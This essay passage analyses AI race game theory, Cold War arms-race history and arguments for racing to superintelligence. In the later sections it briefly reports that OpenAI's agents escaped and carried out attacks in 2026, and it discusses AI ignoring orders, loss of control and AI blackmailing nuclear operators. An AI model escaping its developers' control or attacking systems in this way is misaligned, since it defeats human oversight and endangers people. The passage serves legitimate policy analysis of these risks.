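The result changes when restraint means a slower race. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries for RAND. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives safety less priority, and one of them is certain to build AGI in the end. The model has four quantities:

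- A is what the first country to build AGI receives.
- B is what the other country receives, mainly by adopting the technology later.
- x is the chance that a careful country still comes first when its rival accelerates. It is below one half, and when both choose the same pace their chances are equal.
- c is a cost that falls on both countries if either accelerates. It covers misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

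If a country accelerates while its rival is careful, its chance of coming first rises from 0.5 to 1 − x, where x is the careful country's chance of winning. The expected gain is therefore (0.5 − x)(A − B), where A is the value of coming first and B is the value of coming second. If this gain is more than the shared cost c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, the game is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, whose payoffs have the same order as a stag hunt's. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the gain is 0.25 × 8 = 2, so a shared cost of 1 produces a prisoner's dilemma and a shared cost of 3 produces a stag hunt.

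In this model, the harm from coming second does affect the temptation to cheat, because B is in the formula. Restraint at the baseline pace does not prevent AGI, so a country that keeps to a slowdown may still lose. If both sides keep to a halt, nobody builds AGI, so neither can come second. A government that dreads defeat but expects only a modest gain from victory could therefore be tempted to cheat on a slowdown but not on a halt. This may be surprising, since a slowdown seems to require less of each country. However, a country whose rival cheats may lose more under a halt than under a slowdown.

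Abraham and colleagues set aside chicken and harmony because both need odd conditions in their model, such as a careful country being more likely to win than a hasty one. Those conditions are needed because the model makes c the same whether one country accelerates or both do. If two hasty countries instead create a larger cost, c′, a country facing a hasty rival does better to stay careful whenever c′ − c is greater than (0.5 − x)(A − B). With the numbers above, a cost of 1 for one hasty country and 4 for two produces chicken. Abraham and colleagues list the fixed cost among the assumptions that future work could change. I would not rule chicken out, because two rushed projects mean two systems that might escape, and each project may cut more corners because of the other.

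Abraham and colleagues do not estimate any of the four quantities, so despite their report's title, they have not shown that the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma. They expect both countries to keep accelerating until they share an understanding of the risks and have a way to check on each other. They also modeled a game with many rounds, in any of which AGI may arrive, and found restraint easier to sustain when careful development brings higher payoffs before then. Others have also asked when cooperation would be stable. Among them, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose.

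### When the lead itself is the prize

All these calculations assume that a state cares about what happens to it, and not about how its rival does. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, drop that assumption. They argue that in a geopolitical contest each side values its capability relative to the other's, because defeat by a stronger rival is an immediate danger and AI that pursues the wrong goals is a later one. They write a state's security as

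own capability − ψ × rival's capability

where ψ (the Greek letter psi) measures rivalry and is greater than zero. If safety work slows progress, a state that pauses for safety loses ground to a rival that does not. Both therefore cut safety to the minimum they can live with, and Catalini and colleagues call the result a prisoner's dilemma. They apply the same reasoning to competing AI labs.

The formula makes racing dominant mostly because it leaves out catastrophe. More capability always helps, and a dangerous system is no worse to own than a safe one. The formula also doesn't always produce a prisoner's dilemma. If a restrained state has a capability of 1, a racing state has a capability of 2, and ψ is 0.5, then mutual restraint is worth 0.5 to each state and mutual racing is worth 1, so the game is a deadlock. Mutual racing leaves both states worse off only if ψ is above 1, meaning that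 each minds its rival's progress more than it values its own. At lower values, only an observer who counts the safety that the two players ignore would see a dilemma.

Rivalry still matters a great deal when the payoffs include the risk of catastrophe. In the stag hunt example, with risks of 10 and 15 percent, mutual restraint is worth 3 − 3ψ if each government subtracts ψ times its rival's payoff whenever catastrophe is avoided and catastrophe still costs both of them 10. Racing alone is still worth 2.6, because the rival gets nothing. The temptation to race alone returns once ψ passes 0.13, so governments that dislike their rival's gains even a seventh as much as they value their own are back in a prisoner's dilemma. If they dislike those gains as much as they value their own, each is tempted to race alone until the risk of doing so reaches 29 percent. Without rivalry, a risk of 7 percent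 was enough to deter them. Catalini and colleagues are right that rivalry makes restraint harder, but a high enough risk can outweigh it.

### Telling the games apart

Watching two governments race does not show which game they are in, because mutual racing is an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and deadlock. The games differ in what each government would do if it were sure the other had stopped, and neither has yet been in that position.

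The answer depends partly on what a lead is worth. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that losing would be much less frightening if AI gave the winner no decisive strategic advantage, since other countries could catch up in time and the winner could not dominate them all. In the RAND model, that would bring A and B closer together and reduce the temptation to accelerate. The answer also depends on how much extra speed helps. A frontrunner with an 80 percent chance of coming first at a careful pace can add at most 20 percentage points by hurrying. It may gain less if rivals can steal or copy its models, and Abraham and colleagues note that following close behind could even be better than leading.

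The risks are harder to estimate. Which game fits depends on how much danger racing adds to that of careful development, and on how much more a second racer adds, so an overall estimate of the danger from AI is not enough. The danger added by the second racer distinguishes a stag hunt from harmony, and public estimates of AI risk rarely include it.

Even good estimates would help only if both governments believed them. Suppose one government accepts the 10 and 15 percent risk estimates from the stag hunt example and the other thinks the risk is zero. Racing is then the second government's dominant strategy. The first would prefer that both stop, but it knows the second will race. It therefore races too, because a payoff of −0.65 is better than −1.

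A government can also be wrong about what its rival wants. Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, surveyed US senators, used a stand-in group for the Soviet political elite, and reviewed both countries' public declarations. He concluded that the nuclear arms race might be a "perceptual dilemma", in which both sides most wanted mutual disarmament but each thought the other most wanted to arm alone. If so, both sides had the preferences of a stag hunt, but each believed the other had those of a prisoner's dilemma. Public declarations are weak evidence, because a government that meant to cheat would also say it wanted disarmament. Plous (1993), in *The Nuclear Arms Race*, accepted that the two countries' preferences had resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War.

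A state may be able to learn which game its rival is playing by making a concession and watching the response. In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1987) had people play the perceptual dilemma and the prisoner's dilemma against different strategies. When the other side carried on as before, players stayed competitive in both games. When it took steps towards disarmament, players cooperated significantly more in the perceptual dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma. These players were laboratory subjects, not governments, and a state that expects AI to give its rival a permanent advantage will not want to test the rival's intentions with a large concession. A small, visible concession would risk less, and the rival's response would be better evidence than anything its leaders say.

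## How the Cold War arms race went

For four decades the United States and the Soviet Union each watched how the other responded to its weapons and, occasionally, to its restraint. In the usual account, which draws on a theory older than nuclear weapons, each side armed in reaction to the other and the arsenals grew without limit.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began to describe the causes of war in equations while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. If x and y are the arms of two countries, his equations for the speed at which each builds are

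dx/dt = ky − αx + g

dy/dt = lx − βy + h

The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. α and β measure how much the burden of a country's own arms, in money and fatigue, slows its buildup. The constants g and h stand for grievances, which make a country arm even against a rival that has no weapons. A country's constant is negative if it is content.

The build-up settles if αβ > kl, meaning that the two burdens multiplied together outweigh the two reactions multiplied together. The first country then comes to rest at

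x₀ = (βg + kh) / (αβ − kl)

Suppose that both burdens are 2 and both grievances are 3. If both reactions are 1, each country settles at (6 + 3)/(4 − 1) = 3. If both are 1.5, each settles at 6, and if both are 1.9, each settles at 30. Fear can therefore make an arms race very expensive even when the race settles. If both reactions are above 2, the race never settles. Two countries that start at 3 and have reactions of 3 would reach about 13 after one year and 41 after two. Because the condition for settling depends on the product of the reactions, a race between a nervous country and a calm one can settle even if the nervous country's reaction is well above 2. With reactions of 4 and 0.5, the nervous country settles at 9 and the calm one at 3.75.

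In this model, two countries that scrap all their weapons but keep their grievances start building again at once. But Richardson suspected that people often mistook a rival's defensiveness (k) for aggression (g), which is the mistake central to Jervis's spiral model. He also tried a version in which each country reacts only to the gap between the two arsenals. That version always settles, because a country that catches up has nothing left to react to. Richardson rejected it as a full account because arms races do happen.

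Richardson tested his equations on the alliances that went to war in 1914, France and Russia against Germany and Austria-Hungary. Assuming that each alliance reacted equally strongly to the other, he predicted that their combined spending would rise faster the further it was above a certain threshold. The figures in *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* put that threshold at about £195 million, with spending rising each year by 0.73 of the amount above it.

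| | Average combined spending (£ million) | Actual rise | Rise on Richardson's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1909–10** | 202.0 | 5.6 | 5.1 |
| **1910–11** | 209.9 | 10.1 | 10.8 |
| **1911–12** | 226.8 | 23.8 | 23.2 |
| **1912–13** | 263.9 | 50.3 | 50.3 |

Richardson thought that goodwill between the alliances, which he measured by their trade, could have offset £195 million of military spending. They spent £199 million in 1909, and the race began.

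The fit is remarkable, but it rests on four data points. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) notes that spending would follow the same curve if generals and arms makers in each country pushed it up, or if both alliances were responding to somebody else. Later tests have gone badly for the model, and most surveys find little evidence that military spending follows stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan looked like an exception from 1962, but the pattern seems to have broken down after 1997, at about the time both went nuclear. The failures are also hard to interpret, because Richardson never specified what x and y should measure, and a researcher can keep trying measures until one works.

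Most statistical studies of the superpowers concluded that domestic forces drove each side's arms purchases. Aboughoushe, in *A micro approach to mathematical arms race analysis* (1992), suspected that researchers were using overly broad totals. He found no interaction between the two countries' strategic warhead totals, but he did find action and reaction in submarine warheads between 1972 and 1987, and a strong but lopsided interaction in warheads on land-based intercontinental missiles in the 1960s. The difference is plausible, since a navy planner worries about particular submarines rather than the rival's whole budget.

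### Wohlstetter's challenge

Albert Wohlstetter, an American nuclear strategist, doubted that there had been a race at all. He disputed the claim, made by believers in the spiral, that the United States always overestimated Soviet forces and so built up its own in response to imagined threats. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, Wohlstetter (1974) checked 51 forecasts of Soviet missile and bomber numbers that US defence secretaries had made since 1962. The middle of the forecast range was too high only twice, and in 42 cases the Soviet Union exceeded even the top of the range. It added intercontinental missiles about three times as fast as the middle forecasts implied.

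American forces, meanwhile, were shrinking. Wohlstetter (1974), in *Rivals, But No "Race"*, calculated that inflation-adjusted spending on strategic forces had fallen from over $19 billion in the peak years around 1960 to under $7 billion in 1974. The combined explosive power of American strategic warheads had once been two and a half times its 1972 level. New missiles attracted attention, but few people noticed the removal of some 1,500 medium bombers.

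He also attacked the reasoning. A 1958 study had warned that the Soviet Union would need 50,000 to 60,000 missiles to destroy 4,000 Western launchers, and that the West might then build half a million to destroy the Soviet missiles. Half a million missiles would have cost more than America's national income, so the government would have stopped long before building that many. A bigger threat can also discourage a response. Robert McNamara, defence secretary for most of the 1960s, decided against a full missile defence of American cities because the Soviet Union could build enough missiles to overwhelm it.

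Wohlstetter's figures refute the idea of an endless spiral, but his starting dates favor his argument. The forecasts begin just after the largest American overestimate, and the budgets begin near the top of a huge build-up. A country that has just bought a thousand missiles can slow down while its rival catches up, and the rival may still be reacting to the original purchase. The number of American offensive warheads also rose by about half between the late 1950s and 1972, although they became much smaller on average.

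Paul C. Warnke, a former Pentagon official, replied in 1975 that the two countries were like apes on a treadmill. As his grandson recounts in *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* (2019), Warnke did not dispute the numbers but thought the pursuit of nuclear advantage was pointless. He cited particular weapons that each side had built in reaction to the other. When the Soviet Union moved towards missile defences in the mid-1960s, the United States built its own and put several warheads on each missile to get through the Soviet defences. The Soviet Union then took similar steps. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited the defences but not the multiple warheads.

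Warnke wanted the United States to suspend many of its new programmes and to continue the suspension only if Moscow froze its own build-up. Even if rivals match each other's build-ups, they may not match each other's restraint. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank, reports "virtually no empirical evidence" that others reciprocated American restraint on nuclear weapons and missile defence. The evidence from five Cold War episodes is more mixed.

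### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In June 1946 the United States had about nine atomic bombs and no other country had any. Its representative at the United Nations, Bernard Baruch, offered to give them up. Under the terms in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), an international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mining onwards, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the controls were working, because, Baruch explained, a country giving up a winning weapon "must have more than words to reassure it".

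The Soviet Union wanted the ban to come first. Its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, called the plan a device for keeping the American monopoly. The UN's atomic commission adopted the plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, according to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still faced a Soviet veto in the Security Council.

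Better drafting would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. The historian David Holloway, in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, uses cables between Molotov and Stalin to show that Moscow took the negotiations seriously as propaganda. Stalin approved a proposal for international inspection, but he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Andrei Gromyko, who negotiated for Moscow, said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up the bomb and did not expect President Truman to give up his. The United States also kept adding to its arsenal during the talks, as the Department of Energy acknowledges in its history of the period. Restraint would have meant abolishing nuclear weapons under international control, but neither side tried it, and each asked the other to take the first irreversible step.

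### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–50

The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, ended the American monopoly on nuclear weapons. Some American scientists and officials wanted to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. The US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whether to rush the weapon into development.

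The General Advisory Committee (1949) unanimously advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, although it gave the bomb a better than even chance of working within five years. Six members wanted the United States to renounce it unconditionally. They argued that building it would not deter the Russians from developing their own, and that America's atomic bombs could answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb well enough. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi preferred to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the United States could detect a violation even without inspectors, because nobody could develop the weapon without testing it. The committee still recommended more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield.

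Supporters of the hydrogen bomb thought the Russians would get it sooner or later, and that holding back would make the United States a second-class power at best. Truman sided with them, announcing on 31 January 1950 that work would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control (Truman Library, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950). The first American device exploded in November 1952 with a force of ten megatons (ten million tons of TNT). In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of 0.4 megatons. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990) calls this a boosted atomic bomb and says the Soviet Union first tested a design like the American one three years after the United States did.

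Andrei Sakharov, the physicist behind the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later a dissident, came to think that the advocates had been right about Moscow. In a 1989 passage that appears in Gorelik (2020), *“Different minds” in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story*, he wrote that Stalin and his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, already understood the weapon's potential and would have continued even if America had halted, taking the halt for either a trick or a sign of stupidity. The Soviet effort had intensified in June 1948, some nineteen months before Truman's announcement, which supports his view. But the Soviet programme was still partly a reaction to America, because the spy Klaus Fuchs had sent Moscow a detailed report on American research two months before the effort intensified.

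Sakharov wrote with forty years' hindsight, and in 1949 he was a young physicist without access to Stalin's thinking. Even if he was right, the advisers' case did not depend on Soviet goodwill. Herbert York, who had directed a weapons laboratory that rivalled Oppenheimer's old one, argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that the advisers had been basically correct, because the United States was far enough ahead to risk a secret Soviet programme. The United States had about 170 atomic bombs in 1949 and more than a thousand by 1953. If Moscow had cheated, the United States would have lost time but could still have retaliated.

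### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to America. American intelligence estimated the next year that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged these fears by boasting about his missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing the "missile gap". By September 1961, satellite photographs had reduced the American estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, though the real number was probably about four.

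Khrushchev had chosen to build few of his first missiles, which were cumbersome and slow to fuel, and hoped that bluffing would be enough until better ones were ready. This slow deployment was a kind of restraint, but because he hid it, the United States showed none in return. It had already accelerated its missile and bomber programmes after Sputnik, as Wohlstetter wrote at the time in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*. By 1967 it had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos and 656 missiles on submarines.

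Wohlstetter's later article makes the American error look less like simple panic. Officials had been too slow to predict the first Soviet missile test, and then overcorrected. They also underestimated the number of shorter-range Soviet missiles aimed at Europe by about as much as they overestimated the number aimed at America.

The United States then made the opposite mistake and underestimated the Soviet buildup. In 1965, when the Soviet Union had about 200 intercontinental missiles, McNamara said there was no sign that it wanted a force as large as America's. It had 570 two years later and about 1,500 by 1972. By then each country could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, a condition known as mutual assured destruction.

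### Nuclear tests, 1958–63

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while they negotiated a ban. They had no treaty and no inspectors. Each believed it could detect a large test from afar, but underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes, and the talks stalled over how many inspections Moscow would allow. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, but it did not. France, which had never joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

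On 1 September 1961, two days after announcing that it would resume nuclear testing, the Soviet Union began a series of more than 50 tests in about two months. The series included the largest nuclear explosion ever, about 50 megatons, on 30 October. So many tests could not have been prepared in two days, so the Soviet Union must have been preparing while it was still observing the moratorium and negotiating. The United States responded with an underground test within two weeks, but did not resume atmospheric testing until April 1962. The Soviet Union had gained several months by exploiting the moratorium, but it could not hide the breach, and the United States kept its superiority in deliverable weapons.

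In June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened the American and Soviet governments, Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere so long as other countries did not. On 5 August, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty in Moscow banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. This is a fairly clear case of a rival reciprocating American restraint on nuclear weapons, and so an exception to the think tank's claim that there is "virtually no" evidence of it. The treaty succeeded partly because it left out underground tests, which the three governments could not agree on how to check. The United States went on to carry out more tests after the treaty than before it.

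The treaty therefore did little to slow the arms race, but it stopped most of the fallout. In the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, Sakharov credits the treaty with saving hundreds of thousands of lives, possibly millions. He also thought it had made nuclear war less likely.

### Biological weapons, 1969–92

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The United States kept only defensive research and destroyed its stocks over the next few years. Nixon's advisers considered the weapons unreliable in battle and feared that an American programme would show poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a mass scale. Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire that America would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Oppenheimer's committee had made much the same argument about the hydrogen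 bomb.

The renunciation helped to produce the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The treaty had no inspectors. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Baruch had refused to accept such a veto for atomic weapons.

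The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. From the early 1970s Biopreparat, ostensibly a civilian pharmaceutical business, developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox, and the whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

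Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon and assumed that the Americans were cheating too. That belief would help excuse his own work, but it matches Sakharov's account of how Moscow would have interpreted an American halt to work on the hydrogen bomb. This is the worst failure of restraint among the five episodes, because the cheating was enormous and lasted for about twenty years. It did the most harm to people in Sverdlovsk and gave the Soviet Union no usable advantage over the United States. Nixon had given up weapons he thought his country did not need, since it relied on nuclear weapons to deter attack.

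### The arsenals

The totals below count warheads of all kinds in the two military stockpiles. The Soviet and Russian figures are outside estimates.

| | United States | Soviet Union or Russia |
|---|---|---|
| **1949** | 170 | 1 |
| **1962** | about 25,500 | about 3,300 |
| **1967** | 31,255 (American peak) | about 8,400 |
| **1986** | about 23,300 | about 40,000 (Soviet peak) |
| **Mid-2020s** | about 3,700 | about 4,300 |

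For nearly twenty years after 1967, the number of American nuclear warheads fell while the Soviet number rose almost fivefold. Richardson's equations allow for this, because in them a country with more arms than it can comfortably support will cut some even while its rival is still building. The pattern does not resemble an endless race in which each side's buildup prompts the other to build more. The world total reached about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and is now around 12,000, including retired warheads awaiting dismantling.

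The steep reductions began when the political quarrel eased, which in Richardson's terms means that g and h fell. Many of them, but not all, were made under treaties with detailed inspections. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw nearly all its short-range nuclear weapons from ships and foreign bases, and he invited Moscow to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. Both countries removed thousands of weapons from service, although neither could inspect the other's cuts and Russia never fully accounted for its own. Russia still has perhaps 1,500 short-range warheads, and the United States has about 200.

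## The argument for racing, premise by premise

In 1950, supporters of the hydrogen bomb argued that the Soviet Union would eventually get one, whatever the United States did. People who want the United States to race to superintelligence now make much the same argument about China.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a long essay that reportedly influenced policymakers in Washington. He expected the feedback loop of AI improving AI to turn a lead of months into an enormous one. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes him as saying that superintelligence would bring a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons", and that those who had it would completely dominate those who did not. He also thought a comfortable lead would make America safer, because the country could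 give up part of that lead at the most dangerous moment and use the time to get safety right.

Amodei's version is more surprising because he wants to slow down. In September 2026 he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He thinks an extra year or two of safety work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But in a passage that Bauschard quotes from the same essay, he agrees with Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He says Chinese projects would run risks that American companies are carefully preventing, and even if nothing went wrong, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. So he would let American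 companies slow down only by as much as they are ahead.

The argument for racing has four premises. China will build advanced AI whatever America does. Whoever builds it first will dominate the other permanently. Being dominated would be worse than the extra risk of catastrophe from racing. And a country that is ahead can take the time to be careful. If all four are true, racing is the safest course.

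### Whether China will build it anyway

At least some Chinese companies say they want to build superintelligence. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, described AGI as only a beginning and superintelligence as the ultimate goal. Alibaba had promised earlier that year to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years. By comparison, Microsoft alone planned to spend about $80 billion on data centres in a single year.

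A company's ambition is also weak evidence of a national race. *Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, cites a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University, which found that neither public rhetoric nor the available evidence on investment and resources supported the view that China was racing to AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add three observations that they would not expect in a real race: governments were putting little money into cutting-edge systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many of the best models were free to download. As of October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still saw no Chinese race to superintelligence.

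The story of a race comes largely from the American side. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo writes that American policymakers and think tanks in particular describe the competition as one that the first country to reach AGI wins outright. Technology executives have promoted the same view. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after Trump's inauguration in 2025 to tell him that "America Must Win the AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen used the danger of a Chinese victory to argue against safety regulation. Both men had money at stake, but they could still be right about China.

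Even if China is not racing, the case against a unilateral American halt still holds. On the earlier estimates of the American lead, China would pass America within six to nine months if America stopped altogether and China merely continued at its present speed. Bauschard, who sharply criticizes the race story, agrees that America cannot simply stop while China continues. But Ó hÉigeartaigh's finding does weaken the case for going as fast as possible, because America has less reason to hurry if its rival is not hurrying.

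China's speed may also depend on America's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that racing could be self-fulfilling, because Beijing would conclude that it must race to be safe and that mutual restraint is hopeless. Hostile rhetoric may also discourage cooperation. *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a policy adviser's letter to The Straits Times, argues that Amodei can hardly expect China to negotiate after calling it a grave danger. The letter cites a study in which hostile descriptions of an adversary made people less willing to cooperate with it against a common threat, though the participants were members of the public, not leaders.

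Defenders of racing can reply that evidence from 2025 may go out of date, since a government can start a programme quickly and keep it quiet. They can also point to Sakharov's view that an American halt would not have stopped Stalin's hydrogen bomb. Nobody can rule out that China would carry on in the same way. But when Amodei once called the argument that China would jump ahead "absolutely correct", in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, he expected both countries to keep pushing only "absent very strong evidence of danger". The escape of OpenAI's agents in 2026 helped to change his mind about speed. Officials in Beijing have at least as much reason to fear software that ignores orders, so there is no good basis for assuming that nothing could change their minds.

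### What the first to arrive would win

The second premise is that the winner gets a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to take over the world. Nuclear weapons make such an advantage very hard to get, as the political scientist James Fearon explains in his chapter of a RAND collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

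Fearon argues that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because they let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet nobody can safely invade it. The United States has a far larger economy and arsenal but has not been able to make North Korea give up its weapons. Similarly, a country that became vastly richer through AI would still be unable to conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

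AI would have to do something more specific, such as make it possible to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once. The attacker would need to find and hit every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and hidden store. Thousands of steps would have to work on the first attempt, because nobody can rehearse such an attack. The defender could also add decoys. The alternative is a near-perfect missile defence, but a rival could still smuggle in small bombs or send them by sea. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range, autonomous nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

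Fearon suggests that if AI could break into a country's nuclear command system, the country could disconnect that system from outside networks. He is not sure what anyone could do if AI could brainwash or blackmail the people who run it. But he thinks that if people assume AI could have any imaginable power, racing makes no sense either, because nobody could trust even their own government with that AI.

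The argument is convincing about the conquest of nuclear-armed states, but Amodei's claim was about democracies, most of which have no nuclear weapons. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state take territory from a non-nuclear opponent, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. America could threaten to escalate, but Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. China may care more about Taiwan than America does, so it may accept more risk. Fearon expects AI to help defenders on the whole, because attackers have to expose themselves by crossing open ground. Even so, a Chinese lead could be disastrous for Taiwan without threatening the survival of the United States.

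Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether anyone would get far enough ahead to dominate a rival. An army with very advanced AI might easily defeat one with today's AI, but not one whose AI was only slightly behind. If capability came in numbered levels, they suggest, dominance might require level 30 against a rival's 15, and a one-level lead would bring very little advantage. A rival could also close the gap through theft, since AI companies' security was at about level two or three on a five-level scale, and only the top level would keep out a powerful state.

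The usual reply is that the feedback loop Aschenbrenner expected, often called an intelligence explosion, could turn a small gap into a huge one. That is possible, and Amodei's description of the summer of 2026 makes it easier to believe. But the winner dominates only if it stays in control of its AI, and very fast progress makes that harder. It must also turn its new capabilities into weapons. As Fearon notes, that still means building factories, training soldiers and settling thousands of practical details, and a rival can use the time this takes.

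### Whether losing is worse than the added risk

Bessent has stated the third premise bluntly. In June, he called a Chinese lead America's biggest AI risk (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). By September, he was saying that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins (ChinaTechNews, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race*, 2026).

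The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view during the Second World War, when some scientists feared that the first atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. Most people's views on AI presumably fall between Compton's and Bessent's, and a numerical example shows how much the argument for racing depends on where they fall.

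Katzke and Futerman suppose that American leaders see a 10 percent risk of losing control of a superintelligence if they build it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they do not. The leaders think China losing control of the system would be as bad as China using it to dominate America. They therefore build it, since 10 percent is the smaller risk.

That conclusion depends on ranking Chinese domination level with human extinction. Suppose that China would also have a 10 percent risk of losing control, and would otherwise dominate America. Let d be how bad domination is as a fraction of how bad losing control is. The expected harm from holding back is then

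0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9d)

and the expected harm from building is 0.1, if an American success would prevent a Chinese one and do no harm of its own. Building is better only if d is above about 0.44. If domination is a tenth as bad as extinction, holding back has an expected harm of 0.038, well under half that of building. But if China is certain to build superintelligence, the 0.2 becomes 1, and building is better however small d is. The claim that losing is worse than the risk therefore relies heavily on the claim that China will go ahead regardless.

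Loss of control is also only one of the risks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list four others: deliberate misuse by whoever controls the AI, a war to stop a rival from getting it, a series of shocks that society cannot absorb, and a gradual handover of power to machines because competition rewards it. Making AI do what its developers intend would not remove any of these risks. Addressing them requires laws, treaties and institutions, which a race leaves little time to build. A supporter of racing can answer that a racing rival would bring on most of these dangers anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival were certain to race regardless, because they think no real rival is like that.

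Amodei says that Chinese projects would run risks that American companies are carefully preventing, but in the same essay he describes the OpenAI agents' attacks and says that milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. American companies may still be more careful, but that is a much smaller difference than the one between a safe winner and a reckless one.

### Spending a lead on safety

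Aschenbrenner's idea of sprinting first and being careful later has some merit, because safety researchers learn most from the most capable models. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023. He compares studying the dangers of AI with the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

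But racing also wastes some of that insight. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to learn from each model before a newer one replaces it. Much safety research also consists of testing whether a model is too dangerous to release or develop further, and such tests are of little use to a country that will not stop when a model fails.

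By 2025, competition had already made it harder for companies to stop. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher and another contributor to the RAND collection, wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that let them relax their safeguards if others did. Outside testing of a new model typically took days or weeks, but two years earlier companies had sometimes held a model back for many months. Brundage thinks better testing methods explain only part of the change. These companies were well ahead of China, but their lead did not make them patient because they were mostly racing one another.

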